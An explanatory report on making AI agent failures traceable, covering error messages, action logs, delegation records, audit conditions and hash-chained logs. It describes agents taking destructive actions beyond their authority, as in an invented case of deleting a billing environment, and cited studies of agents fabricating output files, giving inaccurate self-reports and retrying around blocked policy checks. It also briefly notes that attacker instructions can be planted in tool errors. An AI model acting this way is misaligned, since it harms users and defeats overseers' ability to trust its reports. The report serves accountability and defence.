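# Designing AI agents whose failures can be seen and traced to a cause

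## What it means for an agent's failure to be traceable by design

An AI agent is a computer system, usually running on a language model, that acts through other software as well as producing text. It can edit files, query a database, send an email or make a payment. When one of these actions does damage, the people involved want to know what happened and who or what caused it, and they often disagree.

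An agent's failure is traceable by design when the people who built and deployed the agent arranged in advance to have the evidence needed to trace it. They usually do this with error messages that appear when something fails, logs of every action, and records that connect an action to its cause and to the person who authorised it. Otherwise, somebody has to work out what happened afterwards from whatever evidence survives, such as server logs, chat messages and people's memories.

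### How an agent works

An agent combines a language model, which takes in text, and often images, and produces text, with ordinary software that does the rest. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides that software into a harness, which turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and a scaffold, which gives the model access to particular tools and services. The agent runs in a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness carries it out, and the model receives the result and plans again. A tool call is a single request to run something outside the agent, such as a command or a query. The trace is the ordered record of one run's inputs, outputs, tool calls and results.

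An agent can do only what its permissions allow, and those come from a credential (a password, key or token) that other systems check. The harness may also stop at set points until a person approves the next step. For larger jobs, an orchestrator splits the task among worker agents. Reid and colleagues found this arrangement in commercial coding products but rarely elsewhere in industry. They also caution that words like "plan" describe only what the outputs look like and don't imply human-like intent, which matters when people argue about fault.

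In an invented case, an engineer asks an agent to fix a billing report that shows the wrong totals. An orchestrator assigns the diagnosis to one worker agent and the repair to another. The first worker concludes that the environment (the servers, settings and data behind the report) is corrupt. The second picks the quickest repair, which is to delete the environment and rebuild it. The delete command runs under the engineer's login, which has administrator rights, so no system blocks it and nobody has to approve it. Billing stops for the rest of the day, and most of the agents' working records are lost because the agents were running in the same environment. The company blames the agent's vendor, the vendor blames the engineer's permissions, and the engineer points out that the request was about a report. A similar dispute followed a real outage at Amazon involving the company's coding agent,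 Kiro.

### Why the cause is hard to find

When an agent deletes something, a programmer can't depend on finding the line of code that caused the deletion, or on reproducing it by running the agent again on the same input, as they usually can with a conventional program.

Users instruct agents in ordinary language. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online logins, contrasts this with older software, where a button click or a completed form is a clear and auditable grant of intent. An agent has to work out from a sentence, a forwarded email or a scanned invoice how much authority the user meant to give it. For example, "Fix the billing report" leaves open whether the agent may delete servers.

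An agent can also act differently when given identical prompts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from four other countries, attributes this to randomness in the model, differences in the context it receives, and changes in its surroundings. The effect is large even in strong current systems. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) put agents through 100 simulated workdays, three times each. The best agent completed 84.0% of the tasks at least once but only 50.0% every time. In one task, it played a television programming director who may not offer an advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees. It passed every check in one run but made the offer without approval in the other two, and in one of those it then tried to take the offer back.

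A failed task may therefore succeed when run again, which leaves the original failure unexplained. Even two successful runs can differ in their trajectory, meaning the actions taken and their order, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency of trajectory separately from consistency of outcome. It warns that varying sequences of actions complicate compliance audits.

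Borrowed credentials cause a different problem. In *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US standards institute, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo say that people commonly let agents use their logins. This undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that whoever took an action cannot plausibly deny it later. In the billing case, the server's log would name the engineer even though the agent took the action. South recommends "on-behalf-of" delegation instead, where the agent proves what a user has allowed it to do while remaining identifiable as separate from the user.

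Finally, the evidence is often split among several companies. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a service that an agent has harmed can observe the actions, the accounts and the network traffic, but cannot tell from them which vendor's model the agent used or which customer it was working for. The vendor has detailed logs tied to customer accounts, but no efficient way to find the right session among many. The paper acknowledges that human attackers create the same difficulty.

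Long logs can hinder an investigation as much as missing entries. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agent logs are long and often repetitive and loosely structured, and that some tools operate outside the monitored system. An investigator can therefore have too much text to read and still lack the entry that explains the failure.

### What people argue about afterwards

"Who caused it?" combines several questions, at least five in the billing case, so parties who seem to disagree may be answering different ones.

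1. **Which action did the damage?** Presumably the delete command, though someone will say that a missing backup turned an interruption into a loss.
2. **Which component chose it?** The second worker issued the command. It relied on the first worker's diagnosis, the orchestrator had set the task, and one model may have been producing the text for all three.
3. **Who authorised it?** The engineer asked for a repair and lent a login. Neither is plainly permission to delete.
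4. **Did anyone break a rule?** This depends on whether a rule existed. A registered duty is an obligation that somebody wrote down before the event, for example that deletions need a second approver.
5. **Who should pay?** Contracts, insurance and law bear on this at least as much as the facts do.

Establishing who chose an action, who authorised it, whether anyone broke a rule or who owes compensation does not settle the other three questions. The worker may have chosen the command, and the engineer may have authorised it without meaning to. Even if nobody broke a rule, the vendor may still owe compensation under its contract.

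Engineers have mostly worked on the first four. *SARC* (2026) proposes a framework for governing agents in which every trace entry would record the person who made the request, the agent that planned the action, the agent that executed it, the tool, the authority in force at that moment, and the constraints that the system checked. Together these describe the delegation chain, the path of authority from a person through one or more agents to the tool that acted. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) asks, but does not resolve, whether fault lies with the agent that carried out a harmful request, the developers who gave it unrestricted command-line access, or the company whose training left the model open to manipulation. A complete delegation chain could help to identify these parties, but it would not determine which of them is most at fault.

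Even a good record may not settle whether a person authorised an action. NIST warns that people who face constant requests for approval learn to click "allow" by reflex. A logged approval is therefore good evidence that someone clicked, but much weaker evidence that they understood what they were approving.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) draws a useful distinction between accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. The paper breaks auditability down into five conditions. Auditing is the process in which a person reconstructs the system's behaviour, checks it against policy and assigns responsibility.

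They hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. The billing case supports this, since even a diligent audit cannot recover records that were lost with the servers. But auditability is not enough to make a system accountable. If the company had stored a complete log elsewhere but had never written a rule about deletions, an auditor could establish every step and still find no violation.

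### Errors, logs and causes

Designers can aim at three different things, and a system may do well on one and badly on the next.

The simplest way to make a failure traceable is to return an explicit error. Suppose the first worker queried the billing database, the query timed out, and the tool returned an empty table instead of an error message. The data would appear to be missing, and the worker could reasonably conclude that "the environment is corrupt." This is called a silent failure because nothing in the run looks abnormal. An explicit error would have shown immediately where the failure occurred, and might also have prevented the deletion.

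An action log records which actions the agents took, when, with what arguments and under whose authority. It would contain the delete command and, a few entries earlier, the query with its empty result, but it would not necessarily link the two.

Making that connection is called failure-to-cause mapping, and it is the hardest of the three. The fact that the command came after the diagnosis does not show that the diagnosis caused it. *AgentTrails* (2026), a prototype, infers from chronological logs which steps relied on which, revealing dependencies that a reader could not recover from the raw sequence. Its evaluation is still limited because there is no benchmark with known correct answers for judging such reconstructions.

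A good record of causes does not necessarily make an agent behave better. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a format for logging what an agent claimed, on what evidence and after which tests, and states explicitly that the record provides attributability, not correctness. An agent with such a record could be wrong just as often and only be easier to correct.

### Reading in place of reconstruction

Even when an agent's failures are traceable by design, somebody still has to work through the record after a failure. Reid and colleagues observe that, depending on how the logging was designed, investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of actions. Built-in attribution is meant to let them read it directly from the record instead. In the billing case, they would find one entry with the delete command, the time, the worker that issued it, the engineer's login and an empty approval field. Without such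 an entry, they would have to compare the cloud provider's logs with the vendor's, interview the engineer and guess at the rest.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, sorts the links in an agent's record by where they come from. The runtime software can log some of them directly, such as which data a tool used and what it returned. A person or a model infers others afterwards. The weakest links are those that the agent itself reports.

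Questions of responsibility mostly fall in the middle group. If the first worker's diagnosis was responsible for the deletion, then the deletion would not have happened without it. Logs don't record what would have happened, so an investigator has to test this with an intervention such as replay, running the episode again with one element changed. Because runs differ, a single replay would prove little. When the harness itself starts a step in response to an event, however, the software can log the cause as it happens. By building more of the control flow into code, designers can therefore let investigators read some causes in the log instead of inferring them.

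The agent's stated reasoning is also a self-report. If the second worker wrote that it was deleting the environment because the data was corrupt, that sentence is the model's own account, not an observation of the computation behind the command. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored item it never mentions.

An investigator can establish from the log which command ran, which component issued it and whose credential it used. However good the log is, the investigator can only infer whether a vaguer instruction or a login with fewer permissions would have changed the outcome.

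### What a direct test would look like

Traceable design may reduce disputes, or it may only change what they are about. If the engineer and the vendor can both read the same log entry, they have little reason to argue over which agent issued the command. But the log also exposes more things to blame, such as a login with too many permissions, a vague request or a tool that didn't report its own error. The parties can also argue over whether the log is complete and whether the company that kept it can be trusted.

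A direct test would use agent failures whose causes the experimenters had planted. People would take opposing roles, such as vendor, customer and engineer, with money at stake. Some groups, chosen at random, would receive records designed for attribution, and the others would receive only the records a run normally produces. The experimenters would then ask each group the five questions one at a time and measure how often the parties agreed, how long they took and whether they were right.

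The last measure is essential because a log that carries the engineer's name could lead people to agree quickly and unanimously on the wrong culprit. The questions should also be asked separately, because agreement about the command might rise while agreement about payment did not, and a single score for "dispute resolved" would hide that. A company could run a rougher version by comparing its contested incidents before and after it introduced such records, though other things would have changed too.

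Even the technical half of this test would take a lot of work. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not demonstrated a complete audit on a deployed system, which would require a deployment with known violations, a full pipeline of evidence and an evaluator. A successful audit would show that an auditor can reach a defensible verdict, but not that the losing side would accept it. Testing acceptance requires people with a real stake in the outcome.

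## Explicit error messages: what studies of software found

If the tool in the billing case had returned "Error 500" instead of an empty table when the query timed out, the worker agent would have had evidence of a failure, but nobody reading the trace later could have told where the failure came from. To trace a failure, a reader needs to learn from the error message which operation failed, which value or permission was at fault, who supplied it, and whether the operation changed anything before it stopped. A better message would be: "Query to billing_db timed out after 30 seconds. The tool's configuration sets this limit. No data changed." A reader would then check the tool's configuration before blaming the data, the model or the engineer.

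The part about changes matters much more for a payment than for a query, because a payment that times out may still have gone through, and anyone who retries it without knowing that may pay twice.

Most programs tell the user less than this. A crash is visible, but users often mistake it for a bug when one of their own settings caused it. A vague error message shows little more than that something failed. Zhang and Ernst (2015), in *Proactive Detection of Inadequate Diagnostic Messages for Software Configuration Errors*, give the example of Derby, a database that responded to a nonsense value in one of its error-log settings with "Unable to establish connection". JMeter, another program they tested, failed silently when a user asked for an output format that did not exist, saving the results in its default format instead.

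Researchers had studied explicit error messages for years before agents were common, mainly in server software and mainly for misconfigurations, or settings that a user got wrong. Misconfigurations are a good precedent for agents because the user and the developer can each plausibly blame the other.

### Who is to blame for a bad setting

In *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2013) wrote that software developers, themselves included, track bugs and release patches for them but often do nothing about configuration errors because they regard them as the user's fault. Xu and colleagues argued that users should not take all the blame. A setting is an "error" only because it fails to match what the developers required, and the developers may have required something needlessly strict, left the requirement out of the manual, or never written code to check it. One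 storage company's system accepted only lowercase letters in a certain name. When a customer typed capitals, the system failed to recognise the storage, and the diagnosis took 75 rounds of communication and ten collections of logs.

Their tool, SPEX, infers the constraints on each setting from a program's source code. A developer first adds a few lines of annotation (between 2 and 29 in the systems they tested) to show where the program loads its settings. SPEX then follows each value through the code to see how it is used. If the program opens the value as a file, the setting must be a file path. If the program resets every number below 4 or above 255, the valid range is 4 to 255. SPEX also finds settings that depend on each other, such as one that has no effect while another is off.

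A companion tool, SPEX-INJ, breaks these constraints on purpose. It puts one bad setting at a time into the configuration file, starts the program and runs the program's own tests. A program passes if it identifies the bad setting by name, value or place in the file. Anything else counts as a "misconfiguration vulnerability".

The researchers tried this on a commercial storage system and six open-source servers: Apache, MySQL, PostgreSQL, OpenLDAP, VSFTP and Squid. SPEX inferred about 3,800 constraints, and a manual check found its accuracy was above 90% in most categories. SPEX-INJ exposed 743 vulnerabilities, of which only 26 were crashes or hangs. In 35 cases the program exited without identifying the setting, and in 83 it ran but failed a test. In the remaining 599, the program silently changed the user's value (378) or ignored it (221). Some of these may have been harmless, since the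 program still passed its tests, but a user who later noticed odd behaviour would have had no message to help find the cause.

Developers confirmed or fixed 364 of the 743, just under half. Squid accounted for 179 of those, and its developers worked with the researchers to improve how the program checks settings. OpenLDAP's developers confirmed none of their 17. In one case, the server crashed if a user set more than 16 listener threads, a limit the manual did not mention. At least two users had reported the crash as a bug, but the developer refused to change the program or the manual, saying the setting was invalid. In other cases, developers replied that the manual covered the point, or that anyone who changed such a setting would read the source code.

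These refusals by developers are some of the study's most relevant evidence on whether traceable design reduces disputes. The researchers could show which setting caused the failure and how the program had reacted, so there was little factual dispute. The developers still disagreed about whose job it was to prevent the failure. Xu and colleagues name this unsettled division of responsibility as the main obstacle to getting developers to act.

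They also estimated how much their tools could help, using samples of past user problems from four of the systems. Better checks and messages might have avoided 24% to 38% of these problems. In another 18% to 38%, the user had chosen a valid setting that did not do what they wanted. In 4% to 25%, the program had already printed a message containing the faulty setting, but the user still asked for help, perhaps because the wording was confusing.

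### Missing messages and the time they cost

SPEX-INJ checks whether a message points to the faulty setting, which is a crude test of whether a person could understand it. Zhang and Ernst built ConfDiagDetector to check the message's meaning as well. It alters a setting at random, for example by deleting or misspelling its value, and runs the program's tests. If a test fails, it compares the resulting message with the user manual. The message "Number of folds must be greater than 1" does not name the setting, `--fnum`, but the tool accepts it because it closely matches the manual's description of that setting.

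The tool examined 50 distinct cases in four Java programs and found that 25 had no message, 18 had an ambiguous message and 7 had an adequate one. Three graduate students, each with ten years of programming experience, judged the same cases and disagreed with the tool about one. A simpler check for the setting's name or value wrongly rejected good messages more often, with a false positive rate of 16% compared with the tool's 2%. The students judged whether the messages looked adequate without having to use them to solve a problem.

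In *Be Conservative*, Yuan, Park and colleagues (2012) examined 250 user-reported failures in five widely used systems and found that 57% had left no relevant log message. Often this omission was avoidable, because in 61% of all the failures the program's own code had detected an error along the way. When a relevant message existed, developers took about half as long to get from the report to a correct patch. That comparison is suggestive at best, since failures that are easy to log may also be easy to fix.

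For a fairer test, they wrote Errlog, a tool that adds log statements where a program detects an error or could detect one. They then asked 20 programmers to fix five real failures, with a limit of 40 minutes each. For each failure, a random half of the programmers had the added log messages. Programmers with the messages took 10.4 minutes on average, and those without them took 25.7.

The benefit depended on what other information the programmers had. For a crash that they could reproduce and inspect with a debugger, the message made no statistically significant difference. It saved the most time, over 70%, on a Squid failure that they could not reproduce and on an Apache failure caused by a typo in a configuration file. In the Apache case, some programmers without the message did not realise that the configuration was at fault and started debugging the program's code.

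This result calls for caution because only four of the 20 participants knew the code, and the experimenters chose failures for which Errlog could add a useful message, which it does not do for about a fifth of real failures. Still, the comparison was randomised and found a large effect, and this is the only one of the three software studies that measured diagnosis time. None of the three measured whether users and developers had fewer disputes.

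### How an error reaches an agent

In an agent, the model is usually the first to receive an error message, and it then determines what to do and what to report to the user. Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server.

The *Errors* page in the Model Context Protocol's developer documentation distinguishes tool errors from protocol errors. A tool error arrives as an ordinary result with the flag `isError: true` and text for the model to read. A protocol error goes only to the surrounding software, so the model cannot correct it or mention it to the user. A Model Context Protocol proposal reclassified invalid arguments, such as a past date for a flight booking, as tool errors.

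The flag shows that a call failed but not why. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) examined the July 2026 version of the standard and found that a failed tool result has no standard field for the cause, the item to repair, or whether it is safe to retry the request. Mehan then provoked 21 failures on ten live servers. Using the fixed fields alone, software could recognise 18 of them as failures but could not identify the specific cause of any. The other three looked like successes, and only the text showed the failure. Someone who also read the text could find the cause in 19 cases and the faulty item in 18, but could not tell in any case whether the failed call had changed anything. Mehan avoided risky tests, so the sample has no timeouts or half-finished writes, which are the cases where that information matters most.

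Even when a tool returns a clear error, the agent may carry on as if nothing had happened. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) broke one tool call per run across six models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked. In some of the misses, the agent explained the inconsistency away in its report to the user. Also instructing two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference. The six models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so the rates may have changed since.

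An agent may also respond to an error by retrying. After a fault, Kraishan's agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12% to 22% of runs, usually with altered arguments. If one attempt eventually works, the final report can look like a clean success. The earlier attempts may have had effects too, and only a record of every call would show them.

An agent that misreports an error is the worst case for an investigator. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) asked a coding agent to fetch data from a service and write a result file, then made the service refuse access. With the ordinary error message, the agent wrote a result file anyway in 33% of runs with one model and 50% with a larger one. It had no data, so it must have made up the contents. There were only six tasks per model, but the failure is serious because the user receives a finished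 file and the refusal appears only in the trace. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, suggests that the problem also occurs outside experiments. It reports that misalignment between agents and developers became less common over time, but that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the misalignment that remained.

### Which party an error points to

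Woo and colleagues sort errors by what the agent should do next: repeat the call, correct it, or stop and tell the user. This is sensible for recovery but less useful for attribution. A dropped connection and a rate limit (a cap on how many requests a service accepts) both call for a retry, but the first suggests a network fault and the second may mean the agent sent too many requests. Sorting errors by who may be at fault would be more useful for attribution.

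| Error class | Example from the billing case | Party it points to first | What could shift the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The login cannot delete servers | Whoever set the agent's access | The task never required a deletion |
| Bad argument | The query contains a table name that does not exist | The agent that wrote the query | The tool's description gave the wrong name |
| Tool fault | The database times out | The tool's operator | The agent sent an unreasonably large query |
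| Model misjudgement | The agent takes an empty table for corrupt data | The agent's vendor | The tool concealed its own timeout |
| Policy refusal | A rule blocks deletion without a second approver | Whoever requested the deletion | Someone had approved it, but the system lost the approval |

The last column shows why an error class can only start an inquiry. A bad argument looks like the agent's mistake until someone reads the tool's description, much as the OpenLDAP crash looked like the developer's mistake until someone read the settings. Unlike the other entries in the table, model misjudgement usually produces no error message, so an investigator has to infer it from calls that succeeded.

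### Whether clearer errors help agents

If an agent recovers from an error, the error may do no damage. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors and found that agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, compared with 20.6% where they recovered from none. Recovering from only some errors was no better than recovering from none, at 18.0%. These figures don't show that recovery caused the success, because easy tasks may produce errors that are easy to recover from. Several experiments, however, have varied the error messages directly.

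Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had two models play 50 short text games by submitting a plan of commands. When a plan contained an invalid command, the models received one of four kinds of feedback and could try again, up to four calls in all. With a bare error message, the stronger model won 28% of games. It won 36% when the feedback also gave the faulty command and its position, and 72% when the feedback listed the valid alternatives as well. The other model won 16%, 18% and 58% under the same three conditions. Presenting this information as labelled fields or as ordinary sentences made almost no difference.

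So a list of things the agent could do instead helped most. The location of the error helped little, though an investigator would want it most. But the games are simple, and a real tool can rarely list every valid alternative.

Advice in an error message can also do harm when it is written for developers but read by an agent. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular MCP servers. Nearly all stated a cause, and 949 also recommended a next step. For credential problems, 62 of the 67 recommended steps involved a terminal command, a configuration change or a web page, none of which an agent can handle with only the server's tools.

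The researchers then tested five OpenAI models on tasks in which one call failed. When a login had expired, the agents recovered in 82% of trials if the error message stated only the cause. They recovered in 45% if the message also told them to run a terminal command, and in 84% if it named the login tool instead. Adding the terminal command lowered the recovery rate of GPT-6 Astra, the most capable of the five, from 75% to 6%. It usually left the user to fix the problem, although it had a login tool that would have worked.

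Their results for rate limits show that a message can help people trace a failure to its cause while making agents less likely to recover. After the uninformative "Operation failed.", agents recovered in 59% of trials, mostly by trying again. After a message that correctly stated the rate limit, they recovered in 5%. Stopping is a defensible response to a limit, and anyone reading the log would much prefer the accurate message. A message that gave the cause and also named the call to repeat served both purposes, and raised recovery to 88%. When the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing field, the wording hardly mattered, because the agent could find the mistake by looking at the call.

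Where the message appears also matters. Woo and colleagues kept the failed call in the conversation and followed it with a note, placed where a user's message would normally go, that repeated the error and recommended a next step. On a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 points for larger ones. On a second benchmark it had no measurable effect. In the test where the service refused access, the agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs and never invented a file.

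Their method can make failures harder to trace because the software that runs the model adds the note just before the model reads the conversation, and the agent's own history does not include it. An investigator with only that history would read a different conversation from the one the model received. The software does record each change in a server log and a response header, but someone has to keep those too.

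All of these experiments measured what the agents did next. None timed a person diagnosing an agent's failure or tested whether better messages led the people affected to agree about who was responsible. The timing evidence from Errlog probably applies to agents to some extent, since someone reading a trace also has to narrow down where to look, but none of these studies tested that.

### Failures without errors, and errors that reveal too much

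An action can succeed technically and still be a bad idea. In the billing case, the delete command worked as designed, so the server would have returned a success message. With a rule against unapproved deletions, the same command would have returned a policy refusal.

Ray and Goyal ran into a small version of this problem when they tried their method on 15 programming tasks. One of the two models passed the single visible test for every task on its first attempt, so the system had no errors to return, but one of the programs failed a hidden test. Explicit errors depend on someone deciding in advance what counts as a failure. The same limit applies to the valid but unwanted settings in Xu and colleagues' samples.

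Detailed errors can also leak information. A login page that distinguishes an unknown user from a wrong password lets an attacker learn which accounts exist, and a database error may include part of a customer's record. Before publishing the MCP failures, Mehan replaced three of them with minimal versions because the originals could have contained other people's data. Attackers can also use error text to influence the agent. The model reads the text and may act on it, so an attacker who controls a tool can put instructions there. Woo and colleagues warn that their method could make this worse, because it moves the tool's text to a position where the model gives it more authority. They did not test how often such an attack would work.

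A common compromise is to return a short message with a reference number and keep the details in a log that only the operator can open. This protects the data, but a customer who wants to know what went wrong has to rely on a record held by the company they may blame.

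## What an agent's action log must contain, and what it costs

A customer can rely on a log that the opposing company holds only if the log has the right fields and nobody can change them undetected. Choosing the fields mostly means working out in advance what people will ask. Protecting them takes some cryptography, which adds little overhead.

### Building one entry

If the log in the billing case had only the line "14:05:42 delete_environment succeeded" for the deletion, an investigator would learn little beyond the time and the name of the command.

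The line first needs a link to the rest of the run. Logging software usually provides this with a trace identifier, shared by every step of the run, and a parent identifier, which points to the step that started the current one. The investigator can follow the parent identifiers from the deletion to the second worker's repair task, then to the orchestrator, and finally to the engineer's request. The first worker's mistaken diagnosis is not on that path, because the orchestrator started the two workers separately. The log needs another field to show that the second worker received the diagnosis. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype with such a field. It lists the documents and earlier tool results that went into a step, and the environment in which the step ran, such as testing or production.

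The entry should also identify the agent separately from the person whose login it used, and give the agent's version and the exact model behind it. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) give each agent its own pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs its requests with the private key, and a short fingerprint of the public key serves as its identifier. Before the agent starts, their software compares its model, tools and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) with an approved list. This check can catch a substitution that the results don't reveal. When Nguyen and Husain secretly replaced the approved model with GPT-3.5-Turbo, it did the job normally, and nothing stopped it until they switched on the check, which caught every attempt. But the check relies on a report from the machine that runs the agent, so anyone who controlled that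 machine could falsify the report.

For each command, the log should record what the model proposed, what the software ran, and what changed as a result. If a tool added a "force" option that the model never proposed, and that made a deletion skip a warning, the tool's developer would share the blame. An outcome such as "removed 14 servers and 2 databases" is more useful than "succeeded". Bindschaedler and colleagues record all of this but leave out the model's written reasoning because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some vendors' contracts may forbid logging it.

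If somebody approved the command, the log should record who approved it, when, what they decided and the text they saw. The text matters because an engineer who approved "repair the billing environment" may not have known that the command would delete it. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes that reviewers see the action, the reasons for it and its likely effects, and that the system then log their decision cryptographically. Bindschaedler and colleagues want the approver to sign the specific action, since otherwise the approval is only a name that software wrote into a field.

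Refused and failed attempts belong in the log too. Suppose a rule had blocked the second worker's delete command, and the worker had then removed the servers one at a time with a different command. The removals would look like routine maintenance in a log of only successful commands. Nian and colleagues give a similar example, in which a policy check blocks an agent's email and a person approves a reworded version. Without the earlier attempt, an auditor can't tell a run with no blocked actions from a retry that got around the policy. A log with no approval step is also ambiguous, because either nobody asked for approval or nobody recorded it. Markers at the start and end of each phase might distinguish the two, but Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

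Finally, the entry must record the delegation chain, from the engineer to the orchestrator to the second worker, with the scope of authority at each step. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) calls every handover a potential accountability gap, because agents pass on instructions and credentials that other systems rarely verify. Bindschaedler and colleagues store the requesting agent's identity, a pointer to the entry in that agent's own log, and the scope of the authority it passed on. For delegation between companies, they recommend a signed token that states the scope. Nguyen and Husain's log does not yet record who delegated to whom.

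### What the common standard covers

Many companies will take their log fields from a standard instead of designing their own. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, so one vendor's software can read another's records. It represents each operation as a "span" with a start time, an end time, a trace identifier and a parent. The table compares the entry for the deletion with the April 2026 text of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

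| Part of the record | Entry in the billing case | Place in the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and parent | Run 7f2, started by the task "repair billing environment" | Built into every span |
| Agent and model | repair-worker, version 2.3, with the exact model name | Fields for agent identifier, name, version and model |
| Arguments and results | delete_environment("billing"); 14 servers and 2 databases removed | Available, but off by default |
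| Approval | Second person required; approver: none | No field |
| Retries | Attempt 2, after a refusal | An error field, but none for the attempt number |
| Delegation | Engineer, orchestrator, repair-worker; scope: "fix the billing report" | No field for authority |

The software company TinyFish says the gaps exist because the conventions are designed for developers tracing faults. They record which build of the agent ran, which a developer needs to know. An auditor also needs to know who authorised the agent and under what constraints, so a company has to add its own fields for this information.

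The default for recording arguments and results matters just as much in a dispute. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* permits software to capture inputs and outputs only if the application enables it, partly because they may contain personal data and partly because of their size. AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, records both unless the developer turns recording off. A setting that nobody consciously chose may therefore determine whether anyone can later read the arguments of the delete command.

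The conventions are also unfinished. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice, the project now maintains them in a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that on 21 August the new repository still had no official release and marked the conventions as "Development".

Field names have changed between versions. Greptime (2026) lists the changes, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry advises existing software not to switch versions by default, so old and new names can coexist in one company's logs. An investigator who searches under the new name will miss all the older entries and get no error message.

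### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict an auditor has to reach, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is the finding ("comply" or "violate"), r is the responsible component or chain, and σ is the protection against changes to the record. Each part of the verdict depends on a separate condition.

The action must be recoverable from the log. Nian and colleagues measure this by the share of relevant actions that the log lists and the share of necessary fields that it keeps for those actions. If the billing run had ten relevant tool calls, and the log listed all ten but kept only two of the five fields needed to reconstruct each one, the scores would be 100% and 40%.

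The log must cover the phases of the run, including retries, approvals and handovers. Measuring its coverage requires both the share of phases logged and the total length of what is missing, because a log that covers nine phases out of ten may have missed one step or a thousand.

The finding applies only to rules that an auditor can check mechanically from the record, such as "Deletions need prior approval." The framework doesn't yet cover rules that somebody has to interpret, such as "The agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer," and these include many of the rules that people argue about.

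A reader can identify who was responsible only if the log contains the whole chain from the component that acted back to the person who made the request.

The last condition is integrity, which Nian and colleagues grade in four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. An append-only log prevents deletion and reordering, a hash-chained log exposes changes, and outsiders can check a signed log without trusting the system that produced it. Without some protection, the other four conditions are worth little, since someone may have altered the fields they depend on.

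A company sets its own pass mark for each condition, and the paper gives no guidance on what is good enough. This is a weakness in disputes, because a log that captured 99% of relevant actions might pass comfortably and still lack the delete command.

### How one missing field can defeat a rule

Suppose the company required a second person to approve any deletion in production. To check that a deletion followed this rule, an auditor needs the command, the environment, the approver and the time of approval. Call this set of fields F. The auditor may collect them from any relevant log entry, so the approver's name could come from a separate entry for the approval step.

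Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if even one field in F is absent from all the relevant entries. By their definition, a rule can be decided only if every field in F is recovered. If one is missing, the result is ⊥, meaning "undecidable from the record", rather than "comply" or "violate".

If the billing log had no approver field, an auditor could not tell whether the second worker's deletion, or any other, had broken the rule. Nor could the auditor check any other rule that involves an approver, such as one on large refunds. If four of the company's ten rules depended on that field, at most six could be checked, even with millions of entries in the log. If the field were present but set to "none", the auditor would know that the deletion had broken the rule.

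The result follows almost directly from the definition, and Nian and colleagues say it is not deep. The definition is also slightly too strict. If a rule allowed deletions only in testing and only with approval, an entry showing a deletion in production would prove a violation even without an approver field. Still, the practical advice is sound. A company should write its rules before choosing its log fields, because it can't add a missing field after the outage.

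### Hash chains, signatures and outside anchors

A complete log is still weak evidence if one side could have edited it. Altered transcripts were an issue in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.

The usual protection starts with a hash function, which turns any text into a short value of fixed length. The same text always gives the same value, a small change gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody has a practical way to find two texts that share a value. In a hash chain, each hash covers the current entry and the previous hash:

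hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the current entry, H is the hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64-character values. The table uses invented four-character values to show a chain for the billing case, and what happens if someone replaces "approver: none" in entry 3 with the engineer's name and recalculates the hashes.

| Entry | Content | The hash covers | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
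|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First worker queries billing_db; tool returns 0 rows | Entry 1 | 4c1e | 4c1e |
| 2 | First worker reports "environment is corrupt" | Entry 2 and 4c1e | 91ab | 91ab |
| 3 | Second worker runs delete_environment; approver: none | Entry 3 and 91ab | d07f | 3e52 |
| 4 | Cloud service reports 14 servers removed | Entry 4 and the hash of entry 3 | 68b3 | a9c4 |

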